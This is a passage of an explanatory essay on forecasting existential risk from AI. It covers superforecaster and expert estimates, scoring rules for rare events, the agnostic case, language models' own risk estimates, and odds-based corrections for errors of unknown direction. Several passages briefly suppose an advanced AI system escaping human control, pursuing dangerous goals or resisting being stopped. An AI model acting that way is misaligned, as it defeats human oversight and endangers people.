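P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

The benchmark results mainly concern the first part. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried participants both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would multiply either side's estimate of catastrophe by only 1.1.

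The tournament's superforecasters could be further off about timing. In a survey at the end, they gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. When they assumed that such AI would arrive by then, their estimates of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to at least 1.5%. So someone who thinks the superforecasters were completely wrong about timing, but trusts the rest of their reasoning, should raise their figure to at least half of the AI experts' 3%.

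The speed of progress can also change the second part, because rapid progress leaves society less time to prepare. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks.

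Take someone who accepts both figures and, ignoring anything in between, gives rapid progress a 20% chance:

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

If recent surprises lead that person to raise the probability of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate rises to 6%. Faster progress is therefore a good reason to worry more, but the new estimate may still be too high. Suppose the danger is really 1% with rapid progress and 0.2% with slow progress. The correct estimate would then be 0.6%, and the original 3.6% would have been six times too high, even though it rested on an underestimate of progress.

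The panel's forecasts also offer a rough check on whether the 2022 tournament attracted unusually worried experts. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming anything about the pace of progress. The panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, gave a lower chance even assuming rapid progress, and did so after nearly four years in which AI had advanced faster than expected. The people and the question wording differed, but the comparison suggests that the tournament's AI experts were more worried than a broader group of experts would have been.

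Superforecasters gave a smaller AI disaster a higher probability than experts did. They put the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 70%, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. They have also moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. Evidence can apparently bring the groups closer on AI questions where some exists.

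### Scoring forecasts of rare events

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a longer record would not expose people who exaggerate. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

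Forecasters commonly use one of two scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each person must make before F has a 95% chance of having the better average. The answer is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

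The numbers are so large because G's fault rarely matters. G differs from F on only 1% of events, and on those the average loss in logarithmic score is itself no more than about 1%. Writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is therefore of the order of ε². Luck makes single scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts still varies by about √(0.1/N). For this to fall well below ε², N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴:

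N ≈ 1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

The figure of a hundred million questions depends largely on F and G forecasting different events, so that each has separate luck. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G would have identical scores on 99% of them, and the luck on those would cancel out. With the logarithmic score, the number of questions needed would then fall to between 100,000 and 150,000. If the tournament asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, it would need roughly 1,000 to 1,500.

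The even spread of probabilities also makes G's fault a mild one. Half of the events below 1% have a true probability above 0.5%, so in half of the cases where G exaggerates, it is by less than a factor of two. A forecaster who regularly says 1% when the truth is one in a million is much easier to catch. If that person gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, almost certainly none will happen. Had the forecasts been right, the chance of that would have been only

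0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A few hundred questions can therefore show that a forecaster grossly exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but not that the forecaster exaggerates the probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that an excellent record on elections would give nobody a reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

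They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards higher estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think it is rational for forecasters to report the higher end of their range. For smaller errors, the score penalises overstatement more than understatement. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who overstates it tenfold, at 1%, loses 0.0067 on average compared with reporting the truth, nearly five times the 0.0014 lost by one who understates it tenfold, at 0.01%.

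When someone is unsure how large a risk is, their best forecast is the average of the possibilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. If you think a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, your best forecast is about 1%. Your own beliefs imply that forecast, so it isn't an exaggeration, even though it is about 100 times the lower figure.

Short track records make forecasters who give low probabilities look good. If 100 unrelated events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that none will, and a forecaster who said 0.01% for each will then score better than one who correctly said 0.1%. The tournament had some of this problem, since many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Every year without an AI catastrophe also slightly improves the scores of the least worried forecasters, and would probably do so even if the risk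 were a few per cent.

Molly Hickman, one of the researchers behind the tournament, wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor while working at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argued that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible", and that changes in a probability are informative. She did not claim that anyone could score forecasts of extinction. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion came 13 days later. The example shows that forecasters can adjust a probability sensibly in response to news, although that question had an answer within weeks.

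Another of her examples suggests a way to find errors without waiting for a catastrophe. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that also shuts down the American power grid, and would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These numbers cannot all be right, because the second and third already imply a risk of at least

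0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

That is ten times the person's stated estimate. Hickman does not mention the conflict, but real forecasters could easily make the same mistake, and asking them linked questions would reveal it. They could not tell from their answers which of the three numbers to change, so they would know they had made an error but not whether their estimate was too high or too low.

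### The agnostic case

In a paper written before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Agnostics think that this makes the direction of the error impossible to know for now. Their case starts from a simple identity:

reported estimate = true risk + error

Nobody can observe either term on the right. Comparing two groups does not help, because the true risk is the same for both and disappears when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

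(true risk + error of group 1) − (true risk + error of group 2) = error of group 1 − error of group 2

Surveys that compare respondents with nonrespondents, companies with universities, or people before and after a course measure differences between sets of estimates. If the true risk were five percentage points higher, everyone's error (their estimate minus the true risk) would be five points lower, but the surveys would give the same results. They can therefore measure very precisely how biased one set of estimates is relative to another, but they can't show whether either set is too high or too low.

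Knowing the direction of the error requires an assumption that ties some people's estimates to the truth. One such assumption is that people who forecast the near future well also judge the distant future well. So far this favours neither side, because accuracy in the tournament had almost no connection with views on long-run risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

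Forecasts of smaller disasters might also help in judging forecasts of larger ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and if those turn out much too high, the forecasts of larger losses will look doubtful as well. But a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as many people as a thousand. The method works for asteroids because physics links small impacts to large ones, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might cause a catastrophe without a series of smaller accidents first.

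The agnostic case shows that comparing opinions cannot settle whether the estimates err high or low, but evidence about AI itself might. If researchers learned how often advanced systems pursue dangerous goals, or how reliably people can stop them, they could check the estimates against that evidence.

### Asking language models

Estimates from language models might seem free of self-selection, because models do not choose a career or decide whether to answer a questionnaire based on interest in the subject. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment. He repeated each query five times and got valid answers to 97% of them, far above the response rate of any survey of AI researchers.

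The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Nearly nine in ten of the models' answers gave loss of human control as the most likely cause.

Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published surveys. Of the models' written explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The self-selection therefore enters through the training data, because people choose what to write and worried people write more about AI's dangers. Developers also shape the answers when they train a model to behave as they want.

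The close agreement between models adds little evidence, because they learned from much of the same text and so are not fully independent sources. The models released after early March 2026 agreed with one another even more closely than the older ones, which could reflect better understanding or more similar training.

The 10% figure matches the AI researchers' median in the December 2024 survey that Portfolio reported, although Kauk compares the models with the 2023 figure of 5%. Few of the models can have copied the newer result, because AI Impacts published it only in September 2026 and at least half of the models came out before then. But 10% was already a familiar figure in public debate. It is also the kind of round number people choose to mean that a danger is serious but unlikely.

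More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their estimates may be more accurate. But newer models are usually more capable too, and Kauk found no sign that they gave higher estimates after allowing for price and other differences. More reasoning also barely changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges.

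A developer could train a model on text with every published estimate of AI risk removed, and see whether its answer was still near 10%. Researchers could also vary the wording, since Kauk used a single English prompt that asked for a probability between 0 and 1. If asking for odds, or adding examples of very unlikely events, reduced the answer a thousandfold, the 10% would be mostly a result of how the question was asked.

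Specialised AI forecasters deserve more attention because they have a track record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

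Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year, and that nobody has tested AI forecasters on questions about events decades away. Researchers at the institute said that telling an AI forecaster to assume the views of people who expect fast progress does not work, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply.

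The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, to see how well they judge the effects of a single change. Researchers can replay a game from the same point as often as they like and count the outcomes. The same method could test forecasts of rare events. If a forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, it should happen about 100 times in 10,000 replays. If it happened only once, the estimate was clearly too high. The test would not show whether a forecaster who exaggerates rare events in a game also exaggerates the danger from AI.

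### Correcting for an error of unknown direction

Having no more reason to raise the published numbers than to lower them, as the agnostic case holds, does not justify leaving a small probability unchanged. The reason is easiest to see with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose that the odds behind a 1% estimate are either ten times too high or ten times too low, and that both are equally likely. If they are too high, the correct odds are 1 to 990, or about 0.1%. If they are too low, the correct odds are 10 to 99, or about 9.2%. The expected risk is the average of the two:

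0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 9.2% ≈ 4.6%

The correction is upwards because a 1% estimate can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by much more. A 50% estimate can move equally far in either direction, so the average remains 50%. The correction is downwards for estimates above 50%. For example, 90% becomes 73%.

An estimate of 1% is right on average only if it is much more likely to be too high than too low. The required confidence is about 90%:

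0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 9.2% ≈ 1%

The table repeats both calculations for other estimates.

| Estimate | Risk if the odds are ten times too high | Risk if the odds are ten times too low | Average | How sure one must be that the estimate errs high for it to stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.04% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% | 90% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 23.6% | 12.0% | 88% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 52.6% | 26.9% | 83% |
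| 50% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 50% | 50% |

The correction can reverse a regulator's decision. With a 1% limit, a project would pass at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but fail at the corrected average of 1.9%.

But giving each direction of error a 50% chance is itself a judgement about how dangerous AI is likely to be, even if it is meant only to express ignorance. Suppose that before hearing any forecasts you thought the true risk was either 0.1% or 9.2%, and that 0.1% was nine times as likely. If forecasters would be equally likely to say 1% in either case, hearing them say it should leave you 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and their forecast is too high. Your expected risk would still be about 1%. Someone who thinks most feared technologies turn out to be fairly safe might start from a view like this, while someone struck by the shuttle managers' error might start out thinking the higher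 risk more likely.

The assumed size of the error matters as much as its direction. If the odds could be wrong by a factor of three either way, a 1% estimate rises only to 1.6%, but with a factor of 100 it rises to 25%. As the assumed error grows, every estimate approaches 50%. Someone who put the chance of aliens landing next year at one in a million, and then admitted that the odds could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 either way, would have to raise it to about 1 in 200, which is absurd. Ignorance alone cannot justify such an increase, so anyone who uses the calculation needs evidence for how large the errors are likely to be.

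Like the formula for flawed arguments, this correction makes sense only once, and only for an estimate that does not already account for the chance that it is wrong. Applying it a second time would turn 4.6% into about 17%, and further rounds would move the figure towards 50%. But a person who quotes someone else's 1%, thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and has no idea in which direction, cannot consistently keep using 1% as the risk.
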